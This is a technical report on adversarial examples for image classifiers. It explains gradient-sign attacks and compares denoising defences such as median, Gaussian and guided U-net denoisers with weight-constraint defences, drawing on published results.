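# Denoising defences against adversarial examples and how they compare with weight constraints

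## Adversarial examples, gradient-sign attacks and the two kinds of defence

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a machine learning system gets it wrong. In the best-studied cases the input is a picture, and a change too faint for a person to notice makes an image classifier, a neural network that assigns each picture to one of a fixed list of classes, misclassify it. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) introduced the term. Part of its evidence came from MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits whose pixel values run from 0 to 1. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, yet the classifier still got 51% of them right. Alterations computed to mislead it brought its accuracy to zero with a standard deviation of only about 0.06, so the direction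 of the change mattered far more than its size.

This report compares two of the many kinds of defence that researchers have proposed. Denoising defences try to remove the alteration, either from the image before classification or from the network's intermediate values. Weight constraints limit the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so that a small alteration cannot grow into a large one as it passes through the network.

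### Measuring the change and the damage

An image $x$ is a list of $d$ pixel values, and a perturbation $\delta$ is a change to those values. The altered image $x+\delta$ is an adversarial example if the classifier labels it wrongly and the size of $\delta$ is at most some limit $\varepsilon$, called the perturbation size. The literature most commonly measures the size of $\delta$ with one of two norms. The maximum norm, $\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|$, is the largest change to any one pixel value, so an attacker under this limit may alter every pixel value, but none by more than $\varepsilon$. The Euclidean norm, $\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$, combines the changes to all the pixel values, so an attacker under this limit can make a few large changes or many tiny ones.

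The same perturbation can be small in the maximum norm and large in the Euclidean norm. If each of $d$ values changes by exactly $\varepsilon$, the Euclidean length is $\varepsilon\sqrt{d}$. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, set up a public leaderboard whose limits have become common. For CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32 colour images, the limit is 8/255 in the maximum norm or 0.5 in the Euclidean norm. Each image has 3,072 values, so a perturbation that changes every value by 8/255 has a Euclidean length of about 1.74, more than three times the Euclidean limit. Below, $\varepsilon$ refers to the maximum norm unless stated otherwise.

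Pixel scale is a second source of confusion. Image files usually store each pixel value as a whole number from 0 to 255, while many networks use values rescaled to run from 0 to 1. An $\varepsilon$ of 8 on the first scale is 8/255, or about 0.031, on the second. Some papers use neither scale. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) fooled a classifier called GoogLeNet with an $\varepsilon$ of 0.007. That was one step out of 255 on the network's own input scale, and the same step is 0.0039 on the 0–1 scale. On MNIST they used 0.25, about 64 steps out of 255, and justified the large value by noting that the digits are essentially black and white and stay legible. On ImageNet, a collection of ordinary photographs in 1,000 classes, the RobustBench limit is 4/255.

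Robust accuracy is ideally the share of test images that the classifier gets right under every perturbation within the limit. Computing that share is intractable in general, and Croce and colleagues point out that it is NP-hard even for a network with one layer. Researchers instead run a particular attack and count the images that the classifier still gets right. A better attack might cause more errors, so the result is an upper bound on the ideal share. Certificates, which are proofs that no perturbation below a stated size changes the prediction, give a lower bound. RobustBench tightens the upper bound with AutoAttack, which runs four attacks in sequence, each only on the images that the classifier still gets right after the earlier attacks. According to *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a comparison of image classifiers, AutoAttack reduces the accuracy of nearly all models without special robustness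 to below 10%.

### From one gradient step to many

Training relies on a loss $J(x,y)$, a number that is high when the network gives the correct label $y$ a low probability. Training lowers the loss by adjusting the weights, and an attacker can raise it by adjusting the image. The gradient $\nabla_x J$ lists how fast the loss changes with each pixel. For small changes,

$$J(x+\delta,\,y) \approx J(x,y) + \nabla_x J(x,y)\cdot\delta .$$

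Each pixel contributes its own term to the product on the right. The sum is therefore largest when every pixel moves by the full $\varepsilon$, upwards where the gradient is positive and downwards where it is negative. This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x,y)\big).$$

It costs a single pass of backpropagation, the procedure that training already uses to compute gradients.

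Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, turned the single step into many. Their version moves each pixel by a small amount $\alpha$, recomputes the gradient at the new image, and clips any pixel that has strayed more than $\varepsilon$ from its original value:

$$x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\big\{x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x_t,y))\big\}, \qquad x_0 = x.$$

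They set $\alpha$ to 1 on the 0–255 scale and use ten steps when $\varepsilon$ is 8. The method is called repeated FGSM in this report and is also known as the basic iterative method or IFGSM.

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) set the standard form of projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD replaces the clip with a projection, which moves any image outside the permitted range to the nearest permitted image. Under the maximum norm, projecting and clipping are the same operation, so the practical difference is that PGD usually starts at a random point within $\varepsilon$ of the image. An attacker can restart it from many such points and keep the best result. Mądry and colleagues started it from 100,000 random points around each of five images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that other attacks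 that use only gradients would rarely do much better. A full description of the attack includes the number of steps and restarts, and many papers write PGD-10 for ten steps.

All of these formulas are for untargeted attacks, which succeed if the network outputs any wrong label. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks the wrong label in advance and lowers the loss for it. The one-step version is $x' = x - \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x,y_{\text{target}}))$. Kurakin and colleagues preferred targeted attacks on ImageNet because untargeted ones often cause only trivial mistakes, such as confusing one breed of sled dog with another. Their target was the class to which the network assigned the lowest probability. Since targeted attacks are harder, a defence that stops one may still fail against an untargeted attack at the same $\varepsilon$.

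### A linear score and two places to intervene

Goodfellow and colleagues explained why such small changes work with a model simple enough to calculate by hand. Let a classifier compute the score $w\cdot x = \sum_i w_i x_i$ and decide between two classes according to whether the score exceeds a threshold. A perturbation shifts the score by $w\cdot\delta$. To push it up, FGSM moves each pixel in the direction of its weight's sign, and the shift becomes

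$$\varepsilon\sum_i |w_i| .$$

In a linear model, each of the 784 pixels in an MNIST image might have a weight of 0.01 or −0.01. Moving every pixel by $\varepsilon = 0.1$ (on the 0–1 scale) in the direction of its weight's sign adds 0.001 per pixel to the weighted sum, for a total shift of 0.784. If each pixel instead moves up or down by 0.1 at random, most contributions cancel and the typical shift is $0.001\times\sqrt{784} = 0.028$, which is 28 times smaller. The gap widens with more pixels because the deliberate shift grows in proportion to the number of pixels, while the random shift grows only with its square root.

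A defender can reduce the shift of 0.784 by shrinking either the change at each pixel or the weights. A denoiser that cut the change at every pixel from 0.1 to 0.025 would reduce the shift to 0.196, as would cutting every weight from 0.01 to 0.0025.

Both remedies may help less than the arithmetic implies. Dividing all the weights by four also divides the score of the clean image by four, and if the threshold shrinks by the same factor, exactly the same attacks succeed as before. Robustness depends on the margin, which is the distance between the clean score and the threshold, relative to $\sum_i|w_i|$. A limit on the weights helps only if training under that limit finds weights with a higher ratio of margin to $\sum_i|w_i|$. With a denoiser, the remaining shift in the score depends on how the leftover perturbation lines up with the weights, so a denoiser that cleans 700 of the 784 pixels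 may achieve little if the other 84 carry the large weights.

### The same quantities in a deep network

A deep network chains many weighted sums, with a simple non-linear step after each. In the convolutional networks common in image work, a layer slides small grids of weights, called kernels, across its input and produces one grid of values per output channel. Such a grid is a feature map. If $x_c$ is the input's channel $c$ and $w_{c,k}$ the kernel that links it to output channel $k$, the map is

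$$z_k = \sum_c x_c \star w_{c,k},$$

where $\star$ stands for the sliding weighted sum. Feature denoising filters these maps inside the network.

An image denoiser $g$ processes an attacked image $x'$ before the classifier $f$ sees it, so the defended system computes $f(g(x'))$. Fixed filters, such as replacing each pixel with an average of its neighbours, need no training. A trained denoiser usually learns from pairs of clean and attacked images to minimise the pixel difference $\|x-g(x')\|$ between the clean image $x$ and the denoised image. *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (Liao, Liang and colleagues, 2017) instead trains the denoiser to match the classifier's high-level outputs on these two images.

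For weight constraints the central quantity is the Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a function can magnify a change in its input. It is the smallest $L$ for which

$$\|f(x+r)-f(x)\| \le L\,\|r\|$$

holds for every $x$ and $r$. The Lipschitz constant of a linear layer with weight matrix $W$ is its operator norm, $\|W\| = \max_{r\neq 0}\|Wr\|/\|r\|$. Its value depends on the choice of norm. As *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* (2018) sets out, under the Euclidean norm it is the largest singular value of $W$, and under the maximum norm it is the largest sum of absolute weights in any row. The linear score above is a layer with a single row. Its operator norm is $784\times 0.01 = 7.84$, and multiplying by the $\varepsilon$ of 0.1 gives back the shift of 0.784.

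The Lipschitz constant of a network is at most the product of its layers' constants, so it can grow exponentially with depth, as *Parseval Networks* (2017) notes. Szegedy and colleagues calculated Euclidean bounds between 2.75 and 11 for the eight weight layers of AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier, and the product of these bounds is roughly 790,000. Real perturbations grow much less than that, because the direction that one layer magnifies most is seldom the worst direction for the next. Szegedy and colleagues warned that a large bound does not prove that adversarial examples exist. A small enough bound does rule them out. The actual growth of a perturbation from layer to layer is called error amplification. To keep it down, a weight constraint puts a hard limit on each layer's weights, usually on the operator norm, whereas a weight penalty such as weight decay only adds a term to the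 training loss that penalizes large weights.

Adversarial training is a separate defence that researchers often combine with a denoiser or a weight constraint, and its contribution is then hard to tell apart from theirs. It trains the network on attacked images generated afresh as training proceeds. In the formulation of Mądry and colleagues, with $\theta$ for the weights, the aim is

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} J_\theta(x+\delta,\,y)\Big].$$

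An attack such as FGSM or PGD approximates the inner maximum. For the linear score, FGSM solves it exactly. The worst perturbation reduces the margin by $\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i|$, so adversarial training already discourages large weights. Goodfellow and colleagues observed that this effect can weaken once the margins are large enough, while a weight penalty continues to discourage large weights.

### What the attacker knows

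The US standards agency NIST (2025) classifies attackers in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning by how much they know about the system. A white-box attacker knows everything, including the weights. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing and can at most submit inputs and read the answers. Grey-box attackers fall in between. An attacker without access to the target's gradients can still compute adversarial examples on a substitute network and try them on the target. These transfer attacks often work because networks tend to make the same mistakes even when their designs and training data differ.

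The term white-box is ambiguous for denoisers. In what this reference calls an oblivious attack, the attacker has the weights of the classifier $f$ but does not know that a denoiser $g$ precedes it, and so follows the gradient of the loss of $f(x)$. An adaptive attacker targets the whole defended system, starting from the gradient of the loss of $f(g(x))$ and changing the loss or the method wherever the defence interferes. Liao and colleagues labelled their main tests white-box but conceded in a footnote that oblivious would be the right word. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, see almost no value in oblivious tests and call surviving one "an absolute bare-minimum". Their argument comes from computer security, where designers keep secret only what they can replace, such as keys, because they assume attackers will learn how the system works.

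This distinction is less clear for weight constraints. The defence is part of the network's weights, so any attacker who computes gradients on the constrained network already takes it into account. The closest equivalent to an oblivious attack is a transfer attack from an unconstrained copy. White-box scores for a denoiser and a constrained network can therefore come from attackers of very different strength.

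### Why one FGSM step is a weak test

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) point out in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* that FGSM finds the worst perturbation only if the gradient is constant throughout the region the attacker may reach, which means the loss must be close to linear there. Suppose the loss rises for the first 0.01 along the FGSM direction and then drops steeply. A single step of 0.03 passes the peak and may end at a lower loss than it started from. PGD with small steps can stop near the peak.

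Real networks do bend in this way. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that networks were markedly less linear along the FGSM direction than along random ones, which counts against Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation of why the attack works. Kurakin and colleagues saw a practical consequence on ImageNet, where one FGSM step with an $\varepsilon$ of 2 on the 0–255 scale roughly halved the accuracy of the Inception v3 classifier, but raising $\varepsilon$ as far as 32 did little further damage. Repeated FGSM caused more errors than a single step for any $\varepsilon$ below 48.

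The gap can become extreme when a network trains against FGSM itself. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained one this way on CIFAR-10 with an $\varepsilon$ of 8/255. Around the 23rd pass through the training data, its accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%, while its accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to zero. Testing only with FGSM would have suggested that the network had become much more robust. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, examined the same collapse at finer intervals and found that within 100 training batches the direction of the training attack no longer bore any resemblance to the direction that PGD found. This is a case of gradient masking, in which the gradient at the image no longer points towards the adversarial examples nearby. Adding a few steps to the attack did not expose the problem. Accuracy rose to 86% under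 an attack with three steps of 2/255 each, while ten-step PGD was breaking the model.

Carlini and colleagues add that FGSM's inventors meant it to illustrate the linearity of networks, not to serve as a serious test. A defence that scores well against FGSM may be robust, or its gradient may only mislead a single-step attack, and telling which requires stronger attacks. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, treat a one-step attack beating an iterative one as a warning sign, since the iterative attack should do at least as well. Researchers have tested both denoisers and weight constraints against one-step and many-step attacks, with very different assumptions about what the attacker knows, so any comparison of how many attacks each stops has to specify the kind of test.

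## Gaussian, mean and median filters against attacks that ignore them

The simplest denoisers are fixed filters that engineers used to reduce camera noise long before adversarial examples were discovered. Each slides a square window, usually 3×3 or 5×5 pixels, across the image and replaces the centre pixel with a value computed from all the pixels in the window. A mean filter takes their plain average. A Gaussian filter takes a weighted average, with weights proportional to $e^{-r^2/2\sigma^2}$ for a pixel at distance $r$ from the centre, so a larger $\sigma$ blurs more. A median filter sorts the values and takes the middle one.

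Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to have similar values, but a network's gradient often changes sign from one pixel to the next. FGSM adds $+\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$ to each pixel according to that sign, so its perturbation is often a fine speckle over a smoother picture. Averaging neighbouring pixels should cancel much of the speckle and keep most of the picture.

### A 3×3 window on a flat region

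An attacker can add $+\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$ to each pixel in an image patch where every pixel has the same value. If the signs are independent coin flips, the average of the nine changes in a $3\times3$ window has a standard deviation of $\varepsilon/\sqrt{9}=\varepsilon/3$.

If the attack is a checkerboard instead, a 3 × 3 window centred on a raised pixel contains five raised pixels (the centre and the four corners) and four lowered ones. The nine changes add up to $\varepsilon$, so a mean filter leaves $\varepsilon/9$. The median is the fifth of the nine sorted values, which is a raised one, so a median filter returns the checkerboard unchanged. If the attacker raises every pixel by $\varepsilon$, the output of all three filters also rises by $\varepsilon$.

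| Perturbation | Left by mean filter | Left by Gaussian filter, σ = 1 | Left by median filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent ±ε (standard deviation) | 0.33ε | 0.35ε | ε |
| Checkerboard of ±ε | 0.11ε | 0.01ε | ε |
| Uniform shift of ε | ε | ε | ε |
| One pixel changed by c | 0.11c, on nine pixels | at most 0.20c, on nine pixels | 0 |

The median filter has this entry for independent signs because every value in the window is off by exactly $\varepsilon$ in one direction or the other, so the middle value is too. The filter gives each pixel the majority sign in its window, which turns fine speckle into small patches of one sign. This can still weaken an attack, because a pixel keeps its original sign only 64% of the time. In the linear model of the previous section, FGSM shifted the score by 0.784 by matching every pixel's change to the sign of its weight. If those signs are independent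 and the image is flat, the expected shift falls to about 0.21 behind a 3×3 median filter and about 0.09 behind a mean filter.

### Why the worst case does not shrink

Suppose that no pixel changes by more than $\varepsilon$. The weights $w_i$ of a mean or Gaussian filter are non-negative and add up to 1, so the change in an output pixel satisfies

$$\Big|\sum_i w_i\delta_i\Big| \le \sum_i w_i|\delta_i| \le \varepsilon .$$

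Adding $\varepsilon$ to every value in the window would raise the median by $\varepsilon$. Smaller increases cannot raise it by more, and the same reasoning applies to decreases. No output pixel of any of the three filters can therefore change by more than $\varepsilon$, and a uniform shift reaches that limit. All three filters have a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1 under the maximum norm.

If the classifier behind the filter has a Lipschitz constant of $L$, the bound for the whole system is still $L$. The filter neither increases nor reduces the largest possible change to the image, so any benefit depends on the pattern of the attack. A median filter can even triple the Euclidean length of a change, because a single altered pixel can be the median of all nine windows that contain it.

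*A combination of noise and bilateral filters* (Stalder, Grewe and colleagues, 2026) analyses an idealised filter that shrinks every departure from a natural image, so an attacker has to start with a larger perturbation to deliver a given one to the classifier. Real filters fit this assumption only for some patterns. With a 3×3 mean filter, a checkerboard perturbation has to be nine times larger, but a uniform shift needs no increase. Even the idealised filter fails if the classifier makes mistakes very close to the clean image, because the small perturbation left after filtering is then enough to cause one.

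### Early tests and feature squeezing

Most tests of filters use oblivious attacks. Researchers filter the attacked images and count how many the classifier then gets right. This measures the filter's effect on one fixed perturbation, but doesn't test whether another perturbation within the same $\varepsilon$ would get through. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) demonstrated that an attacker who knows about a median filter can find such a perturbation.

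Kurakin and colleagues introduced the usual measure for such tests, the destruction rate, which is the share of successful adversarial images that the classifier gets right after a transformation. They used 1,000 ImageNet images and an $\varepsilon$ of 16 on the 0–255 scale. Blur, random noise and JPEG compression undid as many as 80 to 90% of the examples from iterated attacks, while FGSM examples survived better. They attribute this to the subtler adjustments that iterated attacks make, which a transformation easily disturbs. An attack that works better on an undefended classifier can therefore fail more often when the images pass through a filter it was not designed for.

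The best-known early use of median filters is feature squeezing, which Xu, Evans and Qi introduced in *Feature Squeezing* (2017). Feature squeezing is any operation that merges many possible inputs into one, such as smoothing or rounding colours to fewer levels. They ran oblivious attacks on 100 correctly classified images from each of three collections. The table gives the accuracy and the size of each attack, measured as the largest change to any pixel value on the 0–1 scale. Carlini and Wagner's "few-pixel" attack changes as few pixels as possible but may change each one greatly.

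| Images | Attack and largest change | No filter | 2×2 median | 3×3 median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | None | 99.4% | 99.3% | 99.0% |
| | FGSM, 0.302 | 54% | 61% | 59% |
| | Repeated FGSM, 0.302 | 9% | 16% | 14% |
| | Few-pixel, 0.996 | 0% | 39% | 67% |
| CIFAR-10 | None | 94.8% | 89.3% | not given |
| | FGSM, 0.016 | 15% | 38% | not given |
| | Repeated FGSM, 0.008 | 8% | 56% | not given |
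| | Few-pixel, 0.650 | 0% | 88% | not given |
| ImageNet | None | 69.7% | 65.4% | 62.1% |
| | FGSM, 0.008 | 1% | 22% | 33% |
| | Repeated FGSM, 0.004 | 0% | 28% | 41% |
| | Few-pixel, 0.898 | 0% | 85% | 81% |

The median filter did best against the few-pixel attack, as expected from the arithmetic for isolated pixels. Against FGSM on ImageNet, the 3×3 filter left two-thirds of the images misclassified, even though the perturbation was only about 2/255. Accuracy under repeated FGSM recovered more on the two colour datasets, but those perturbations were also half as large.

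In a follow-up note, *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (2017), the same three researchers tested a 2×2 median filter against attacks that look for the smallest change that causes an error. On the first 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, accuracy under the untargeted attacks rose from zero to between 66% and 71%, while clean accuracy fell from 78.3% to 73.0%. They argued that these attacks are easy to undo because they move an image only just into the wrong class, so a small further change can move it back.

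They did not recommend using a filter alone as a defence, because an attacker could exploit it. Feature squeezing instead compares the network's outputs on the original and filtered images, and flags the input as adversarial if the outputs differ too much.

### How the result depends on the pattern

In *Search Space of Adversarial Perturbations against Image Filters*, Dang and Matsui (2020) compared Gaussian and median filters with 3×3 and 5×5 windows. They photographed a vending machine, a keyboard and a computer mouse, and used targeted, repeated FGSM with up to 500 steps to make Inception v3 label each photo a street sign. They ran the attack with the perturbation measured in each of three norms: the sum of absolute changes, the Euclidean norm and the maximum norm.

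All four filters restored the probability of the correct label to between 0.45 and 0.91 under the first norm, compared with 0.12 to 0.80 under the Euclidean norm and only 0 to 0.27 under the maximum norm. The 5×5 median filter defeated the targeted attack on all three maximum-norm images by removing the street-sign label, but it did not restore a confident correct label. The comparison is only suggestive because it covers three photographs and no $\varepsilon$ is stated. Dang and Matsui also noticed that the maximum-norm attack degraded the pictures most, so the filters may have failed there simply because the perturbations were larger.

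*Generative Adversarial Perturbations* (2017) trains a network to produce perturbations and compares them with repeated FGSM at the same size, $\varepsilon=16$ on the 0–255 scale. Gaussian blur with $\sigma=1.25$ undid 23% of the repeated-FGSM examples but only 8% of those from the trained generator. With $\sigma=0.5$, it undid none of either.

*Checkerboard* (2026) tests blurring directly on checkerboard patterns, but in backdoor attacks rather than adversarial examples. In a backdoor attack, an attacker slips a pattern into the training data so that the network later responds to it with a chosen label. On CIFAR-10, a one-pixel checkerboard with an amplitude of 10/255 still worked on 96% of images after Gaussian blur with $\sigma=0.5$, but on fewer than 1% with $\sigma=1$. A 3×3 Gaussian window reduces a checkerboard's amplitude to about a third of its original value with $\sigma=0.5$ and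 to about 1% with $\sigma=1$.

Coarse patterns are harder to remove. Co, de Maupeou and Muñoz-González (2018), in *Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks*, generated perturbations with Gabor noise and Perlin noise, two formulas that graphics programmers use to draw textures. The attacker needs no gradients and can add the same pattern to every image. On 5,000 ImageNet images with an $\varepsilon$ of 16 out of 255, the median Perlin pattern made Inception v3 misclassify 57.7% of the images and the median Gabor pattern 49.1%, compared with 22.3% when the images were unaltered.

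Co and colleagues then retrained Inception v3 with a median filter in front of it, so that the network could adjust to filtered images. They tested 1,000 patterns of each kind at $\varepsilon$ values of 4, 8, 12 and 16. The typical share of misclassified images fell by 13.2–16.9% under Perlin noise, but only by 7.2–10.8% under Gabor noise. Even with the filter, the median Perlin pattern caused the network to misclassify over 40% of images at an $\varepsilon$ of 16. They suggest that the patterns persist because they swing all the way between $-\varepsilon$ and $+\varepsilon$. Where a band is wider than the filter's window, all the noise inside the window has the same sign, so the median filter can't remove it. The filter weakened Perlin noise more, probably because the most effective Perlin patterns on this network had fine bands.

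Two tests from 2026 gave very different results for how much blurring helps. *Dithering Defense* (Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues, 2026) put a wide Gaussian filter ($\sigma=3$, 9×9 window) in front of DINOv2, a large pretrained vision network, and attacked the unfiltered network with 50 steps at an $\varepsilon$ of 3/255. The filter raised classification accuracy from zero to 88.6% under PGD. It raised accuracy from 0.4% to only 69.7% under an attack that averages gradients over randomly resized, rotated and otherwise altered copies of the image, so that the perturbation survives processing. This second attack was not designed for this particular filter, but because it anticipated some kind of processing, it left accuracy 19 points lower than PGD did.

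Mukta, Sanjida and colleagues (2026), in *Preprocessing Failure and Adversarial Detection in Depthwise-Separable Edge Vision Systems*, obtained far weaker results with FGSM on 500 images that all their networks had classified correctly. Their smallest $\varepsilon$ was 0.001 on a scale from −1 to 1, which is about an eighth of one step out of 255 and too fine for an ordinary image file to store. For the standard network ResNet50, a Gaussian filter with $\sigma=2$ raised accuracy from 5.8% to 29%, and a 5×5 median filter raised it to 22%. For MobileNetV2, a compact network for phones, the same filters raised accuracy from 9.2% to 18% and 13% respectively.

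Mukta and colleagues blame the design of compact networks, which filter each channel separately before mixing the channels. They tested only three networks, so this is a hypothesis, and it does not explain why ResNet50 recovered much less than DINOv2 did from a perturbation more than twenty times larger. The two tests also used different images, filters and attacks, so a recovery rate from one does not reliably predict how the same kind of filter would perform elsewhere.

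### The cost on clean images

Filters also remove real detail. The median filters in *Feature Squeezing* barely lowered clean accuracy on MNIST, but lowered it by 4.3 to 7.6 percentage points on ImageNet and by 5.5 on the small CIFAR-10 images. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) describes a 2017 contest entrant who put a median filter in front of adversarially trained networks and reported no loss on clean images. The loss from smoothing evidently differs between networks. In *MissClick* (2026), a Gaussian filter with $\sigma=1$ and a 3×3 window lowered the clean accuracy of one model that locates buttons on screenshots from 84.2% to 80.8%, but lowered another's only from 88.3% to 87.7%.

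How much smoothing harms performance also depends on the task. The wide blur that Belousov and colleagues used lowered clean classification accuracy from 94.9% to 90.8%. With no attack, the same blur lowered the accuracy of PaliGemma, a model that answers questions about pictures, from 72.7% to 56.9% on questions with a number as the answer. *ARB4WM* (2026), a benchmark for agents that steer simulated machines from images, points to a similar problem in balancing a pole on a moving cart, the task where its defences recovered least. Smoothing can blur the thin pole that the agent has to follow.

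## The guided denoiser: design, training and the authors' own tests

A fixed filter applies the same rule to every image, so it blurs fur and printed text along with the adversarial noise. A trained denoiser can learn from examples which patterns attacks tend to add. In *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Gu and Rigazio (2014) tested denoising autoencoders, networks that compress an input and then reconstruct a clean version of it. The autoencoders removed much of the adversarial noise, but Gu and Rigazio found that the combined autoencoder and classifier could be fooled by even smaller perturbations than the classifier alone.

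The earlier experiments used MNIST's small images of digits. Three years later, Liao and colleagues built a denoiser for ImageNet photographs, and it won a 2017 competition between defences. Their main contribution was a different training goal, which they adopted after an ordinary denoiser cleaned the pixels well but the classifier still mislabelled the images.

### A network that predicts the perturbation

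The denoiser is a U-net, a design from medical imaging that produces an output as detailed as its input. The first half of the network processes the image at progressively coarser resolution, and the second half works back up to full resolution. Both halves are built from the same basic unit, which consists of a layer of 3×3 kernels, a normalisation step that rescales the layer's outputs, and a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which sets negative values to zero.

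1. Five blocks process the image on the way down. The first has two units and keeps the full resolution. The other four have three units each and halve the width and height, so the last block works on a grid a sixteenth as wide and as high as the image.
2. Four blocks process the result on the way up. Each one enlarges the coarse feature maps by interpolation, stacks them with the maps that the downward half produced at the same resolution, and processes the two sets together.
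3. A layer of 1×1 kernels turns the final maps into an estimate of the perturbation, $d\hat{x}$.
4. The network subtracts the estimate from its input to give the denoised image, $\hat{x} = x^* - d\hat{x}$.

The links between the two halves in step 2 are called lateral connections. Without them, all the fine detail would have to pass through the coarsest grid. Liao and colleagues also built a version without them, a convolutional autoencoder, which lowered the classifier's accuracy on clean images from 76.7% to 58.3%. With the lateral connections, accuracy was 75.3%. The subtraction in step 4 also makes the task easier, because the network only has to learn the perturbation, not how to reconstruct the whole photograph.

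### The training images and the test attacks

Liao and colleagues trained the denoiser to protect an Inception v3 classifier that had already been trained on ImageNet, and they kept the classifier's weights fixed. They took 30 training images from each of the 1,000 classes and attacked each image in seven ways, which gave 210,000 attacked images. Four of the attacks used FGSM, with one computed on each of Inception v3, Inception-ResNet v2 and a ResNet, and one on all three networks together. The other three used repeated FGSM with two, four and eight steps, computed on the three networks together. They drew $\varepsilon$ at random from the whole numbers 1 to 16 on the 0–255 scale, which all values of $\varepsilon$ in this section use. Training took 20 to 30 passes through the data.

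The tests used 10,000 other images and an $\varepsilon$ of 4 or 16. The "white-box" set contains FGSM on Inception v3 and four-step repeated FGSM on the same three networks as before. The "black-box" set applies the same two methods to Inception v4, which was not used in training. The denoiser had therefore been trained on the attacks in the white-box set, but with different images.

None of these attacks takes the denoiser into account. Liao and colleagues say in a footnote that their white-box attacks "should be called oblivious attacks according to Carlini and Wagner's definition". In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) described three attackers to test methods for detecting adversarial examples, and considered the oblivious one the weakest. Even their black-box attacker knows which defence is in use and how it was trained, but not its exact parameters.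 By that standard, the black-box tests of Liao and colleagues are oblivious too.

The footnote is easy to miss because the abstract reports greater robustness to "either white-box or black-box" attacks without qualification. Liao and colleagues did argue that black-box attacks matter more in practice, because attackers seldom have a real system's weights. They released their code and trained weights as TSAIL's *Guided-Denoise*. In *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, Athalye and Carlini (2018) used that release to attack through the denoiser, reducing the defended classifier's accuracy to zero at an $\varepsilon$ of 4. All the accuracies below come from oblivious attacks.

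### Fewer pixel errors but hardly any more correct labels

Liao and colleagues first trained the U-net with the usual loss for a denoiser, the total absolute difference between the clean image and the denoised one:

$$L = |x - \hat{x}| .$$

This is the pixel-loss denoiser, which Liao and colleagues abbreviate as PGD in their tables. It is unrelated to the PGD attack. The next table compares the denoiser's effect on pixel error with its effect on accuracy, using the figures for each attack from their supplement. Pixel error is the average absolute difference from the clean image.

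| Attack | ε | Pixel error before denoising | Pixel error after | Accuracy before denoising | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 4 | 0.0209 | 0.0142 | 21.6% | 31.0% |
| Repeated FGSM | 4 | 0.0146 | 0.0138 | 7.4% | 8.9% |
| FGSM | 16 | 0.0613 | 0.0159 | 23.9% | 21.8% |
| Repeated FGSM | 16 | 0.0260 | 0.0168 | 4.8% | 5.9% |

The denoiser removed almost three-quarters of the pixel error against FGSM at an $\varepsilon$ of 16, but accuracy fell by two points. Accuracy averaged over both attacks at that $\varepsilon$ was 13.8% with the denoiser and 14.4% with no defence.

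The U-net denoiser adds an average error of 0.0150 to a clean image, about as much as it leaves in an attacked one. Yet the classifier got 75.3% of the denoised clean images right and only 21.8% of the images denoised after FGSM at an $\varepsilon$ of 16. Since the amount of error was nearly the same, its arrangement must have caused the difference in accuracy. Similarly, the autoencoder without lateral connections left more than twice as much pixel error as the U-net at this $\varepsilon$, but accuracy was higher, at 36.7%, perhaps because its heavy blurring also destroyed more of the attack's pattern.

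The pixel-loss denoiser helped more against attacks computed on Inception v4, raising accuracy from 61.2% to 67.5% at an $\varepsilon$ of 4 and from 41.0% to 55.7% at 16. Perturbations computed on another network fit Inception v3 less closely, so removing part of them may be enough to restore the right label.

### Measuring error amplification

To find out where the damage came from, Liao and colleagues compared the classifier's internal values on clean and altered images. If $f_l(x)$ is the list of values that layer $l$ produces for the clean image $x$, and $x_p$ is an altered version of that image, the perturbation level at the layer is

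$$E_l(x_p, x) = \frac{|f_l(x_p) - f_l(x)|}{|f_l(x)|} ,$$

where the bars add up absolute values. If a layer's clean values add up to 400 and the altered image changes them by a total of 40, then $E_l$ is 0.1. Dividing by the clean total makes layers of different sizes comparable.

Liao and colleagues calculated $E_l$ for 30 images under four-step repeated FGSM at an $\varepsilon$ of 16, with Gaussian noise for comparison. After pixel-loss denoising, the perturbation at the network's input was much smaller than in the original attack. It grew from layer to layer, and at the top it was far larger than the perturbation from Gaussian noise and close to that from the undefended attack. They named this growth the error amplification effect. The sample was small, and they chose this attack because pixel error was a very poor guide to accuracy under it. However, several other groups have since measured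 similar growth.

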